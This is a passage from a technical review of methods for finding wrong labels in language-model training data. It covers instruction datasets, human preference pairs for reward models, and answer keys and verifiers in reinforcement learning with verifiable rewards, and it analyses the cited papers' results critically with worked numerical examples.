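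Accidental cues can produce the same pattern. If one hospital prints its name on every scan and most of its patients have the same disease, the network can learn the name instead of the disease, and any wrong labels from that hospital will have low losses. A sample for hand-checking should therefore include some of the examples with the lowest losses as well as those with the highest.

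## Filtering instruction data and human preferences for language models

Developers usually turn a pretrained language model into an assistant by fine-tuning it on instructions with example responses, then training it further on people's preferences between responses. Both kinds of data contain errors. Training dynamics can help find them, but a filter that works for an image classifier needs some changes before it can be used on this data.

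### What changes during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often lasts only one to three epochs, so there is little training history for each example. In a one-epoch run, the model trains on each example once, which gives a single loss. An advantage of this loss is that the model has not yet had a chance to memorize the example.

The loss on a written response is also harder to interpret than the loss on a class label, because it is a sum over tokens (words or parts of words), −Σ ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If a 200-token answer has an average loss of 0.50 per token, its total loss is 100, and a wrong digit that adds 6 raises the average only to 0.53. A correct answer in an unusual style might average 0.70 and so look more suspicious than the wrong one. Ranking by total loss instead would mostly pick out long answers.

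A pretrained model may already assign the right answer a high probability, in which case a wrong answer has a high loss from the first training step. But a high loss can also mean that the example contains something new to the model, which is often the reason for including it.

### Ranking instruction data by correctness

*Identifying Noise in Human-Created Datasets using Training Dynamics from Generative Models* (Hanafi, Jindal and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors built for encoder models don't transfer directly to generative ones. Encoder models such as BERT read a whole text and output a class, while generative models such as GPT-2 write one token at a time, and their confidence is often unreliable. The paper's method, TDRanker, therefore ranks examples by correctness, the share of epochs in which the model's output matches the given label. Over a fixed number of epochs, this gives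 the same ranking as the count of wrong predictions described earlier.

They added wrong labels to three public text datasets, trained for 20 epochs, and corrected the 10% of examples that each statistic ranked lowest. The table shows how many of those examples had wrong labels.

| Dataset, noise rate and model | Random choice | Variability | Confidence | Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI, 10%, GPT-2 | 8% | 9% | 2% | 34% |
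| QNLI, 10%, BERT | 15% | 14% | 15% | 29% |
| OpenBookQA, 5%, GPT-2 | 4% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| OpenBookQA, 5%, BERT | 6% | 6% | 5% | 5% |
| MELD, 10%, GPT-2 | 9% | 5% | 15% | 42% |
| MELD, 10%, BERT | 16% | 16% | 20% | 48% |

Correctness is clearly the best statistic on QNLI and MELD. But confidence and variability did little better than a random choice on BERT too, so the table doesn't show that they work on encoders and fail on generative models. This is probably because Hanafi and colleagues define confidence as the model's confidence in its own output, whereas *Dataset Cartography* uses the probability of the given label. If the label is "no" and the model answers "yes" with 95% confidence, their version ranks the example among the easiest, while the original would rank it among the most suspicious. The experiment doesn't test the original statistic on either kind of model.

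The gains in accuracy also need to be compared with those from random selection. GPT-2's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose from 27% to 50% after the correction, but it reached 47% when the corrected examples were chosen at random, so most of the gain came from 20 further epochs of training. On QNLI the advantage over random selection was larger, at 79% against 73%. When the procedure was repeated, ranking examples by correctness removed noise about twice as fast as the other rankings did. The paper reports progress even at a noise rate of 70%, but each round supplies true labels for the selected examples, so even random selection would reduce the noise.

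The team then applied TDRanker to conversations written by a commercial annotation service. In one set of 600 questions, annotators had marked whether each question makes sense without the earlier conversation. A researcher found problems in 52 of the 100 lowest-ranked examples and one of the 100 highest-ranked. Twenty of the 52 had a correct label but badly worded text, and much of the bad wording came from annotators whose first language wasn't English. Deleting such examples makes the data tidier but also removes wording that real users produce.

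The method worked much less well on written responses. For question rewriting, a larger language model had to judge whether each output matched the annotator's version. In one of the two rewriting datasets, the bottom of the ranking had only 5% more serious wording errors than the top. All the models in these tests were small, and Hanafi and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for larger ones.

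### One adapter for correct labels and one for wrong ones

*Weed Out, Then Harvest* (2025) replaces the fixed cut-off with a learned one. Its method, Delora, uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the pretrained weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Delora trains two adapters on the same data, a clean adapter to fit the correct labels and a noisy adapter to fit the wrong ones. The noisy adapter sets the threshold for each example. Roughly, a label counts as correct if the clean adapter supports it more strongly than the noisy one. A model then trains on the selected examples, so its mistakes don't affect the selection.

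The data doesn't mark which labels are wrong, so Delora divides the labels between a clean adapter and a noisy one by constraining how each adapter's weights change. The ablations in *Weed Out, Then Harvest* use Trec, a small dataset for classifying questions. Without the constraints, wrong labels influenced both adapters, and they failed to learn different things. Constraining the noisy adapter let it absorb the wrong labels, and constraining the clean one as well improved detection further.

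Delora still relies on the memorization effect, so its noisy adapter could fit rare but correctly labelled questions, which a model also learns late. Its tests cover text classification, where each example has one label, but not free-form responses.

### How a flipped preference looks

A preference pair consists of two responses to one prompt and a label saying which is better. Developers use such pairs to train a reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model converts two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response, σ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>), where σ(*m*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>). If *m* is the margin, meaning the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, the loss on a pair is

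ℓ = −ln σ(*m*) = ln(1 + e<sup>−m</sup>)

Suppose a reward model scores a good answer 2 points above a bad one. If the label is right, the margin is 2 and the loss is 0.13. If someone flipped the label, the margin is −2 and the loss is 2.13. The two losses always differ by the size of the margin, so a flipped label is easy to find only when the model scores the two responses far apart. With a margin of 0.2, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80.

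Label noise keeps the margins small. By the earlier reasoning about the noise matrix, an ideal reward model trained on labels of which 30% are randomly flipped gives the better response a probability of 0.70. The margin is then 0.85, and the loss is 0.36 for correct labels and 1.20 for flipped ones. With 40% flipped, the margin falls to 0.41 and the losses are 0.51 and 0.92.

### Two reward models that choose pairs for each other

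In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) recorded the loss of each preference pair while training on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. Most pairs had a low and steady loss. Some had a high loss throughout, and others had a widely varying loss and nearly random predictions. People also found many pairs in this last group hard to decide. A reward model trained on only the easiest-to-fit half of the data led to a better language model than one trained on all of it.

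Their method, Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), applies the exchange used in Co-teaching to preference pairs:

1. Two reward models score every pair in a batch.
2. Each model selects the pairs with its highest σ(*m*), which are also those with its lowest loss. The share it keeps is one minus the estimated noise rate.
3. Each model updates its weights on the pairs that the other selected.
4. In each epoch, a curriculum orders the pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. This is meant to keep the two models at a similar level.

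Steps 2 and 4 can conflict. If consecutive batches follow the sorted order, the early ones contain mostly correct labels and the late ones mostly wrong labels. Keeping 60% of every batch would then discard many good pairs early in the epoch and keep many bad ones at the end. Sorting the pairs only coarsely, or applying the cut across the whole dataset, would reduce this problem.

The main tests use a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, a separate collection of response pairs for testing reward models. Skywork-Reward is a more carefully curated training set than HH-RLHF.

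| Training data | Labels flipped on purpose | Standard reward model | CRM | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0% | 66.5% | 77.6% | 11.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 20% | 65.8% | 76.2% | 10.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 64.4% | 74.4% | 9.9 |
| Skywork-Reward | 0% | 83.9% | 86.2% | 2.3 |
| Skywork-Reward | 20% | 69.4% | 78.8% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Reward | 40% | 60.6% | 69.4% | 8.8 |

The paper's headline result is a gain of 9.94 points with 40% of labels flipped. But the gain on HH-RLHF is even larger with no flips added, so it can't come mainly from removing added flips. The Skywork results are better evidence that CRM filters out flipped labels, because the gain there is small on the original data and large when flips are added.

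A single reward model trained with rDPO, which corrects the loss for an assumed noise rate, achieved much of the gain on the original HH-RLHF data, reaching 74.0%. With 40% of the labels flipped, it scored 62.8%, below the standard model. CRM's gain at 40% flips was smaller on held-out pairs from HH-RLHF itself, at 1.1 points (from 60.0% to 61.1%).

CRM was more accurate than three variants that removed the exchange, removed the curriculum, or let each model select its own pairs. The self-selection variant is the most informative because it changes only which model does the filtering. Its result supports the view that using a second model makes each model less likely to reinforce its own mistakes. In another test, a larger and a smaller reward model both improved when they selected pairs for each other, so the second model can be smaller than the first. None of the variants averages the scores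 of two separately trained reward models, which would show whether the exchange is worth adding.

Better reward models also led to better responses. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare its responses with reference answers. On helpfulness, the language model trained with CRM won 44% of comparisons and lost 14%, while the one trained with the standard reward model won 32% and lost 25%.

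### Reducing the weight of doubtful pairs

CRM has to decide in every batch whether to keep a pair. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, instead estimate how likely each label is to be right and adjust the training target accordingly. Their method assumes that every pair has one true preference and that each annotator reports it with a fixed probability *η*, the annotator's reliability. If the model gives the annotator's choice a probability *p*, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the label is right:

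*w* = *pη* / [*pη* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *η*)]

The training loss is then −*w* ln *p* − (1 − *w*) ln(1 − *p*), so the given label has weight *w* and the reversed label has weight 1 − *w*. The method sets the annotator's reliability to the average *w* over all their labels, and alternates between refining *w* and refining the reliabilities. In practice, it updates the reliabilities gradually after each batch.

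The force that moves the margin towards the given label is 1 − *p* in ordinary training and *w* − *p* in RE-PO. Whenever the annotator's reliability *η* is above one half, *w* is larger than *p*, so the force still points towards the given label, even if *w* is near zero. The formulas therefore don't support the paper's claim that a weight near zero reverses the direction of training for a reliable annotator. The table gives the values for *η* = 0.8.

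| Margin | *p* | *w* | Force, ordinary training | Force, RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| −5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

RE-PO therefore learns most from pairs where the model's preference is uncertain, and it almost ignores labels that the model's preference strongly contradicts. It trains towards the reversed label only if its estimate of the annotator's reliability is below one half.

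Cao and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the true reliabilities if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. This is a strong condition, since the model is also trained on the noisy labels. They tested RE-PO with four methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In most cases it raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of responses, by up to 7.0 percentage points. Without annotator identities, the method would have to assign all labels the same reliability and could not tell careful annotators from careless ones.

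SelectiveRM, from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses. It works on single responses labelled good or bad. The cost of matching label *i* with the prediction for response *j* is

*C*<sub>ij</sub> = ‖*z*<sub>i</sub> − *z*<sub>j</sub>‖² + ℓ(*r*<sub>i</sub>, *r̂*<sub>j</sub>)

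The first term is the squared distance between the two texts in the features of a pretrained model, and the second is the loss of the prediction *r̂*<sub>j</sub> against the label *r*<sub>i</sub>. If a response labelled "bad" resembles many that the model predicts to be good, every match for it has a high sum of the two terms. Among the matchings that cover a fixed share of the data, one minus the estimated noise rate, the method finds the one with the lowest total. SelectiveRM gives no weight to labels outside this matching, so it drops some examples as well as weighting others.

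With 20% of labels flipped, ordinary training had a mean squared error of 0.083 on HelpSteer and 0.089 on PKU-SafeRLHF, two datasets with rated responses. SelectiveRM reduced these errors to 0.063 and 0.057, while Co-teaching reduced them to 0.080 and 0.082. A version of SelectiveRM without the distance term still reached 0.065 and 0.062, so most of the improvement comes from leaving some labels unmatched. These tests used a small network trained on features from an existing reward model. Those features already contained information about human preferences, which probably makes errors easier to find than on a new task.

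### Pairs that are easy for the wrong reason

All the methods so far treat a pair as reliable when the model's scores agree with its label, but the scores can agree for reasons other than response quality. If annotators usually chose the longer response, a reward model can learn to reward length. It will then easily fit every pair whose chosen response is longer, even when that response is worse. CRM would select these pairs first, and RE-PO would give them weights near 1.

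*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a reward model's preference depends on style by editing the preferred response without changing its content. Before training, simple rules shorten repetitive text, remove headings and bullet points, or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. The method keeps an edited version only if it shares enough words with the original. For mathematics and code, the edited version must also keep all the numbers. During training, the current reward model scores the edited versions too. A pair's sensitivity *s* is the average change in its margin, plus a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The pair's weight in the loss is max(0.1, 1 − *s*).

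For example, suppose two pairs both have a margin of 2 and therefore the same loss, 0.13. For the first pair, two edits reduce the margin to 1.9 and 1.7, an average change of 0.2, so its weight is 0.8. For the second, they reduce it to 0.5 and 0.3, an average change of 1.6, so it gets the minimum weight of 0.1.

The tests use RM-Bench, whose hard questions include responses with misleading surface features. A reward model based on Qwen3-4B scored 41.3% on these questions after ordinary training and 50.0% with DynaCF. Guessing between two responses gives 50%, so ordinary training had made the model worse than chance, and DynaCF removed that bias but only brought the model up to chance. The larger Qwen3-8B improved from 49.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy on easy questions hardly changed, and training required about 12% more computation.

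The sensitivity has to be computed on the model as it trains, because a model has no shortcuts to detect before it has learned any. When Liu and colleagues computed it once before training, accuracy on the hard questions was 38.5%, lower than with no weighting. Computing it once after a short warm-up gave 40.2%, and updating it more often raised accuracy steadily to 50.0%.

The edits can also remove features that matter. For example, a person may prefer a numbered list because it is easier to follow than a paragraph. DynaCF treats such a preference as superficial based on its own rules, without evidence from the annotators.

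### Disagreement that looks like error

Two people can give opposite labels to the same pair of answers without either making a mistake. Suppose 1,000 people carefully compare a detailed answer with a concise one, and 800 prefer the detailed answer. An ideal reward model gives the detailed answer a 0.80 probability of being preferred, so the loss is 0.22 for each majority label and 1.61 for each minority label. The losses would be the same if everyone preferred the detailed answer but 20% clicked the wrong button.

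Now suppose that 5% of each group click the wrong button. The concise answer gets 190 sincere votes and 40 mistaken ones, all with the same high loss. A filter that removes these 230 votes discards the sincere ones along with the mistakes, and it keeps the 10 mistaken votes for the detailed answer. All the remaining labels favor the detailed answer, so the reward model learns that everyone prefers it.

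Agreement rates don't show which explanation is right either. Zhang and colleagues cite reports from Anthropic and NVIDIA that annotators are consistent only 60 to 70% of the time. If that is the chance that two annotators agree, and both make random errors at the same rate on pairs with a clear answer, the error rate would be between 18% and 28%. Agreement would be the same if nobody made errors but only about 72 to 82% of annotators preferred the more popular response in each pair. Real data probably contains both errors and differences of opinion.

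Each of these methods makes an assumption that favours the majority. RE-PO assumes that each pair has one true preference, so it estimates a lower reliability for an annotator who consistently prefers concise answers when most others do not. If the estimate falls below one half, RE-PO trains the model against that annotator's preferences. SelectiveRM excludes labels that contradict those of similar responses, as minority views do by definition. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs clean labels to be more consistent than noisy ones, but they discuss attackers, rather than honest disagreement, as the risk to this assumption.

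The experiments can't show whether filtering removes minority preferences along with errors. Randomly flipped labels are errors that reflect nobody's opinion, so removing them always counts as success. Benchmarks such as RewardBench accept one answer for each pair, and a model can score higher on them after losing a minority's preferences. CRM's results on the original HH-RLHF data fit this concern. It gained 11.1 points on RewardBench but only 4.3 points (from 68.1% to 72.4%) on held-out labels from HH-RLHF's own annotators. The smaller gain may mean that CRM removed errors that are also present in the held-out labels, or that it moved the reward model away from what those annotators wanted.

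### The estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF is noisy

Pan and colleagues estimate the noise in five datasets with Cleanlab, a program that flags an example when a model's predictions contradict its label strongly enough.

| Dataset | Labels from | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
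| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

A flag shows that a model and a label disagree, but the model may be wrong. A model that had learned nothing about which responses people prefer would disagree with about half the labels. The disagreement rate for SHP is close to that, so it may reflect how hard the preferences are to predict more than how many labels are wrong. The standard reward model in the CRM tests also disagreed with 32% of held-out HH-RLHF labels.

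Another problem is that the paper models single responses, while HH-RLHF and SHP record choices between two. If the analysis labeled every chosen response "good" and every rejected one "bad", the better of two poor responses would count as good, and the worse of two excellent ones as bad. A model that judges each response alone would contradict both labels, even though the annotators' comparisons were correct. This could explain why the two datasets built from comparisons have by far the most flags, while those with ratings for individual responses have few.

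HH-RLHF also combines comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harmlessness. The same refusal can be the worse response when annotators are asked to judge helpfulness and the better one when they are asked to judge harmlessness, so a model that isn't given the instruction may flag labels that followed it correctly. The 39% is therefore better read as the share of labels that one model could not explain. The paper doesn't test what happens when a developer removes the flagged labels, because its experiments add artificial errors to the three datasets with few flags.

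Removing the flagged labels would be risky because, along with careless clicks, they probably include comparisons between two poor responses, unusual requests and the views of people who differ from most annotators. If one group of annotators wrote or preferred responses in a different style, a filter could remove a much larger share of that group's labels than of everyone else's. Comparing removal rates by annotator, language and type of request would show whether this happens, if the dataset records those details.

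Asking the same person again separates careless mistakes from opinions better than any loss does. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose all 230 who chose the concise answer see the pair a second time and still make mistakes 5% of the time. About 180 of the 190 who meant their choice would repeat it, but only 2 of the 40 who clicked the wrong button would. A repeated choice is therefore almost certainly a real preference, unless the person misunderstood the instructions. Asking for a short written reason would usually reveal such a misunderstanding.

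If the disagreement is real, the developer can keep it in the training target. When annotators split 80 to 20 on a pair, the target can be 0.8 instead of 1, which trains the reward model toward a margin of 1.39 instead of one that keeps growing. A single score still ranks the majority's choice first. To rank answers differently for different people, the reward model would also need information about who is asking or what kind of answer they want.

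## Correcting answer labels during reinforcement learning

Developers don't need a reward model when a program can check a response directly. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on a verifier's pass-or-fail results. In mathematics, the verifier compares the model's final answer with an answer key, which serves as the given label. If the key is wrong, the verifier can reward a wrong answer and give no reward for the correct one.

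### How GRPO uses the key

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and the verifier gives each one a reward *r* of 1 or 0. The advantage of an attempt is

*A* = (*r* − *μ*)/*σ*

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to its size. GRPO also limits how far one step can change a probability, and it often penalizes the model for moving away from its starting version.

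Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12. Of eight attempts, five answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 9. With the correct answer key, the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct attempt has an advantage of 0.375/0.484 = 0.77. The table shows the results for the same eight attempts when the key is wrong.

| Answer key | Attempts rewarded | Advantage of "12" | Advantage of "15" | Advantage of "9" |
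|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (correct) | 5 | 0.77 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| 15 (wrong) | 2 | −0.58 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 40 (wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the key is 15, training discourages the five correct attempts and encourages the two that match the wrong key. If the key is 40, all eight rewards are zero, so the model learns nothing from the group and the computation is wasted. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong key like 15 an active noisy label, because the model can produce that answer, and one like 40 an inactive noisy label.

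Formally, a wrong label is inactive only if the model gives it a probability of zero. Language models give almost any string some probability, so in practice inactivity is a matter of degree. A wrong answer with a probability of 1% appears at least once in about 8% of groups of eight attempts, and one with a probability of 10% appears in 57%. Even a rare match has a strong effect, because a single rewarded attempt among eight has an advantage of 2.65.

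### Why small-loss selection fails here

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model trains on its own outputs, so a wrong answer label produces no gradient if the model never generates a matching answer. In image classification, by contrast, a wrong label affects training even if the network would never predict it.

When all eight attempts get the same reward, every advantage is zero, and so is the part of the loss that depends on the key. This happens when the model reliably gives the key's answer, but also when it never does, so a filter that prefers small losses would readily select problems with inactive wrong keys.

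Yang and colleagues tested the small-loss method of Gui and colleagues on a set of problems in which half of the answer keys were wrong. With inactive noise, small-loss selection gave an average accuracy of 36.6% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 36.1% for plain GRPO and 38.0% for random selection of problems. With active noise, small-loss selection gave 18.1%, which is below the 24.8% the model scored before training, while plain GRPO gave 35.5% and random selection 34.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the uninformative groups that small-loss selection picks. Such groups would explain a lack of progress, but not a fall below the starting accuracy.

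Estimating a noise transition matrix doesn't help either, because a mathematics problem has no fixed list of possible answers.

### Replacing a key with the majority answer

The loss is a poor guide to which answer keys are wrong, but the model's answers contain some evidence. Yang and colleagues took the most common of the eight answers to each problem as the model's prediction and compared it with the true answer. Early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on problems with right and wrong keys. Later, accuracy on the problems with wrong keys lagged behind. This resembles the memorization effect in classifiers.

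Their explanation is that the problems share one set of weights. An update from a correctly labelled algebra problem can make the right method more likely on a mislabelled one. They model the average change in favour of the right answer on mislabelled problems as

*γ*(1 − *ρ*)*G*<sub>c</sub> − *ρG*<sub>n</sub>

where *ρ* is the noise rate, *G*<sub>c</sub> and *G*<sub>n</sub> are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and *γ* measures how much learning from one problem helps on another. The right answer gains as long as this is positive. If the advantages are equal and *γ* is 0.5, up to a third of the keys can be wrong. If *γ* is 0.1, the limit falls to 9%.

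Online Label Refinement (OLR), the method that Yang and colleagues propose, uses this early period to correct the keys:

1. For the first few epochs, train on the given keys. At every visit to a problem, record the majority answer and its share of the eight attempts.
2. After that, fit a straight line to the recorded shares. The slope must be above 0.05 per epoch.
3. Check that the current majority answer is also the one that has been the majority most often so far.
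4. If both conditions hold, use the majority answer as the key for this epoch. Otherwise use the original key.

Suppose the majority answer stays the same for four epochs while its share rises from 0.25 to 0.375, 0.5 and 0.625. The epochs differ from their mean of 2.5 by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the shares differ from their mean of 0.4375 by −0.1875, −0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.1875. The slope is the sum of the products of these differences, 0.625, divided by the sum of the squared epoch differences, 5, which is 0.125. One more attempt gives the majority answer in each successive epoch, so that answer replaces the key.

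Eight attempts are a small sample for estimating a slope. If an answer's true share stays at 0.5 for five epochs, chance alone will produce a slope above 0.05 about one time in six. The second condition doesn't prevent this, because the majority answer can stay the same while its share fluctuates.

OLR also fits the line to the whole history and decides again in every epoch, so in longer runs it can drop a replacement that most attempts still give. If the share in the example rises to 0.75 in the fifth epoch and stays there, the slope falls below 0.05 by epoch 11. OLR then returns to the original key, although six of eight attempts still give the replacement answer. Keeping replacements permanently would avoid this, but OLR could then not undo a mistaken one.

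### Results and sensitivity to settings

The main tests use Qwen3-4B-Base, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and 800 problems from the DAPO-Math collection. For inactive noise, Yang and colleagues replaced keys with strings the model was unlikely to write. For active noise, they used wrong answers the model produced during training. The table shows average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks.

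| Wrong keys | Inactive, plain GRPO | Inactive, OLR | Active, plain GRPO | Active, OLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 44.9% | 38.2% | 44.0% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 44.4% | 37.0% | 38.7% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 44.9% | 35.5% | 41.9% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 38.9% | 35.0% | 37.2% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 25.1% |

OLR performs as well with 50% inactive noise as with 10%. More than 90% of the majority answers it selected were correct, compared with less than 70% of those it did not select under active noise. OLR also needs almost no extra computation, because GRPO already generates the eight attempts.

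The given answer keys are still useful even when half of them are wrong. Yang and colleagues also tested TTRL, which ignores the keys and always rewards the majority answer. It reached 36.9%, slightly above plain GRPO at 50% noise but well below OLR.

The size of the gain is uncertain because it depends heavily on the settings. With 50% active noise, accuracy was 41.9% at the recommended slope threshold of 0.05, but 35.4% at 0.025 and 36.8% at 0.075, compared with 35.5% for plain GRPO. Changing the length of the initial period had a similar effect, with 41.9% at four epochs and 37.1% at either two or six. (The text recommends five epochs, but the headline figures are identical to those listed for four.) Real optima are usually broader than this, so some of the peak probably comes from variation between runs, which the paper doesn't report. Someone with a new dataset also could not count on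 finding the best setting.

OLR still improved accuracy with a larger training set. With 4,000 problems and half of the answer labels wrong, it raised accuracy from 40.5% to 46.1% under inactive noise and from 37.8% to 41.4% under active noise. The gains were much smaller with a larger model. Qwen3-8B-Base improved from 46.8% to 47.1% under inactive noise and from 40.5% to 41.7% under active noise, although it gained more on tests outside mathematics.

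### When the majority is wrong

The theory behind OLR assumes that, before training, the model is more likely to give the right answer to a mislabelled problem than the wrong answer it is labelled with. Yang and colleagues say their measurements support the theory's assumptions, but their evidence for this one is that the model is right more often on correctly labelled problems than on mislabelled ones. That doesn't show which of the two answers is more likely on a mislabelled problem. The assumption can fail on hard problems, where a common mistake may be more likely than the right answer.

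OLR also needs the right answer to become more common than every other answer, not just the wrong key. Suppose the key is correct, but the model gives the right answer in 5% of attempts and makes the same mistake in most of the others. In about two-thirds of groups of eight attempts, none matches the key, so all the advantages are zero and the update does nothing to discourage the mistake. If training on other problems makes the model more consistent, the mistake's share of attempts may rise from 0.5 to 0.875 over four epochs. Both of OLR's conditions then hold, and OLR replaces the correct key with an active wrong one.

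He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a reason to expect such cases. They studied training without answer keys, where the reward comes from the model's own confidence or from a majority vote. They argue that all such rewards sharpen the model's existing preferences, which helps if the model is usually right when it is confident and does harm if it is confidently wrong. In their experiments, performance rose and then fell with every method of this kind, and the timing of the fall depended more on the model's initial knowledge than on engineering choices.

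A rising share is weak evidence that an answer is right, because sharpening also raises the share of a favoured wrong answer. The slope condition offers some protection against mistakes the model makes with full confidence from the start, because if all eight attempts already agree, the slope is zero and the original key stays.

OLR is less vulnerable to collapse than pure majority voting because it keeps the original label whenever its conditions for replacing it aren't met. The small dataset may also have helped prevent collapse, since He et al. found that training on small, specialized datasets avoided it even when every initial majority was wrong. The results on 800 and 4,000 problems therefore don't establish that OLR would avoid collapse on a much larger set.

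### Random errors in the verifier

Researchers disagree about how much damage wrong rewards do if nobody corrects them. The most optimistic account comes from Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?* They consider a verifier that makes random errors and summarize its quality as

*J* = TPR − FPR

where TPR (the true-positive rate) is the share of correct attempts that get a reward and FPR (the false-positive rate) is the share of wrong attempts that do. In the simplest version of their model, the proportion *p* of wrong attempts at a problem changes at the rate

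d*p*/d*t* = −*η* (*J*/*σ*) [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

where *η* is the learning rate and *σ* is again the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* alone determines the direction. If *J* is positive, wrong attempts become rarer until they disappear. If it is negative, they take over, and if it is zero, the average reward is the same for right and wrong attempts and the model drifts.

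To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem, and flipped the rewards at random. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems at the start. The table shows the results after two epochs, averaged over five runs.

| *J* | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
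| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same *J*, which the equation can explain. For a problem that the model solves 12.8% of the time, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so learning starts about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives.

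The paper's stronger claim is that noise slows learning without changing the final result, so *J* = 0.5 requires about twice as many steps. The experiments don't test this because they stopped after two epochs, when the noisy runs were still behind. The paper's formulas for late training also imply a larger delay. With 20% false positives and 30% false negatives, reducing wrong attempts to 1% takes about 4.6 times as long as with a perfect verifier, and reducing them to 0.1% takes about 14 times as long. A developer with a fixed budget would see lower accuracy either way.

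### Correcting rewards for known error rates

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also assume that the verifier errs at fixed rates, and they use those rates to adjust the update. With a false-positive rate *ρ*<sub>0</sub> and a false-negative rate *ρ*<sub>1</sub>, their backward correction replaces the observed reward *r* with

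(*r* − *ρ*<sub>0</sub>)/(1 − *ρ*<sub>0</sub> − *ρ*<sub>1</sub>)

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. A correct attempt then gets 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 on average and a wrong attempt gets 0, the same as with a perfect verifier.

This correction has no effect if GRPO normalizes the rewards afterwards, because subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected rewards in the update without the usual normalization.

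Their forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, *ρ*<sub>1</sub>. It gives a rewarded attempt a weight of *ρ*<sub>1</sub> and an unrewarded one a weight of *ρ*<sub>1</sub> − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The average weight is 0 for a correct attempt and −0.7 for a wrong one, so training works by making wrong attempts less likely. The forward correction also avoids the backward correction's division, which produces very large values when the two error rates add up to nearly 1.

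Cai and colleagues flipped rewards at these rates while training models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics. They report that both corrections brought accuracy close to that of training on clean rewards. In a harder test, the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Average accuracy fell from the starting model's 20.3% to 17.6% without correction, but rose to 31.9% with the forward correction. The fall is surprising because *J* was at least 0.35 throughout, so the equation of Rad and colleagues predicts improvement. Either the variation in error rate between formats matters more than the equation accounts for, or something else in the setup hurt the uncorrected run. The corrected runs also skip normalization, which could explain part of their advantage.

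Cai and colleagues also ran tests with the real errors of a rule-based answer checker. Such checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one analysis the paper cites, 38% of the responses marked wrong were right. To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they had a small language model recheck a random sample of rejected answers. The forward correction raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the plain checker on four models. Using the small model's verdicts directly as rewards lowered accuracy on three of the four, so the small model was more useful for estimating the error rate than for judging individual answers.

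### Wrong keys from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. Shao and colleagues had reported that training on entirely wrong keys came within 5% of training on correct ones on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. For the wrong keys, they used answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been marked incorrect. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of these keys and found that eight were correct, usually because the problem had several valid answers or the checker had not recognized an equivalent form.

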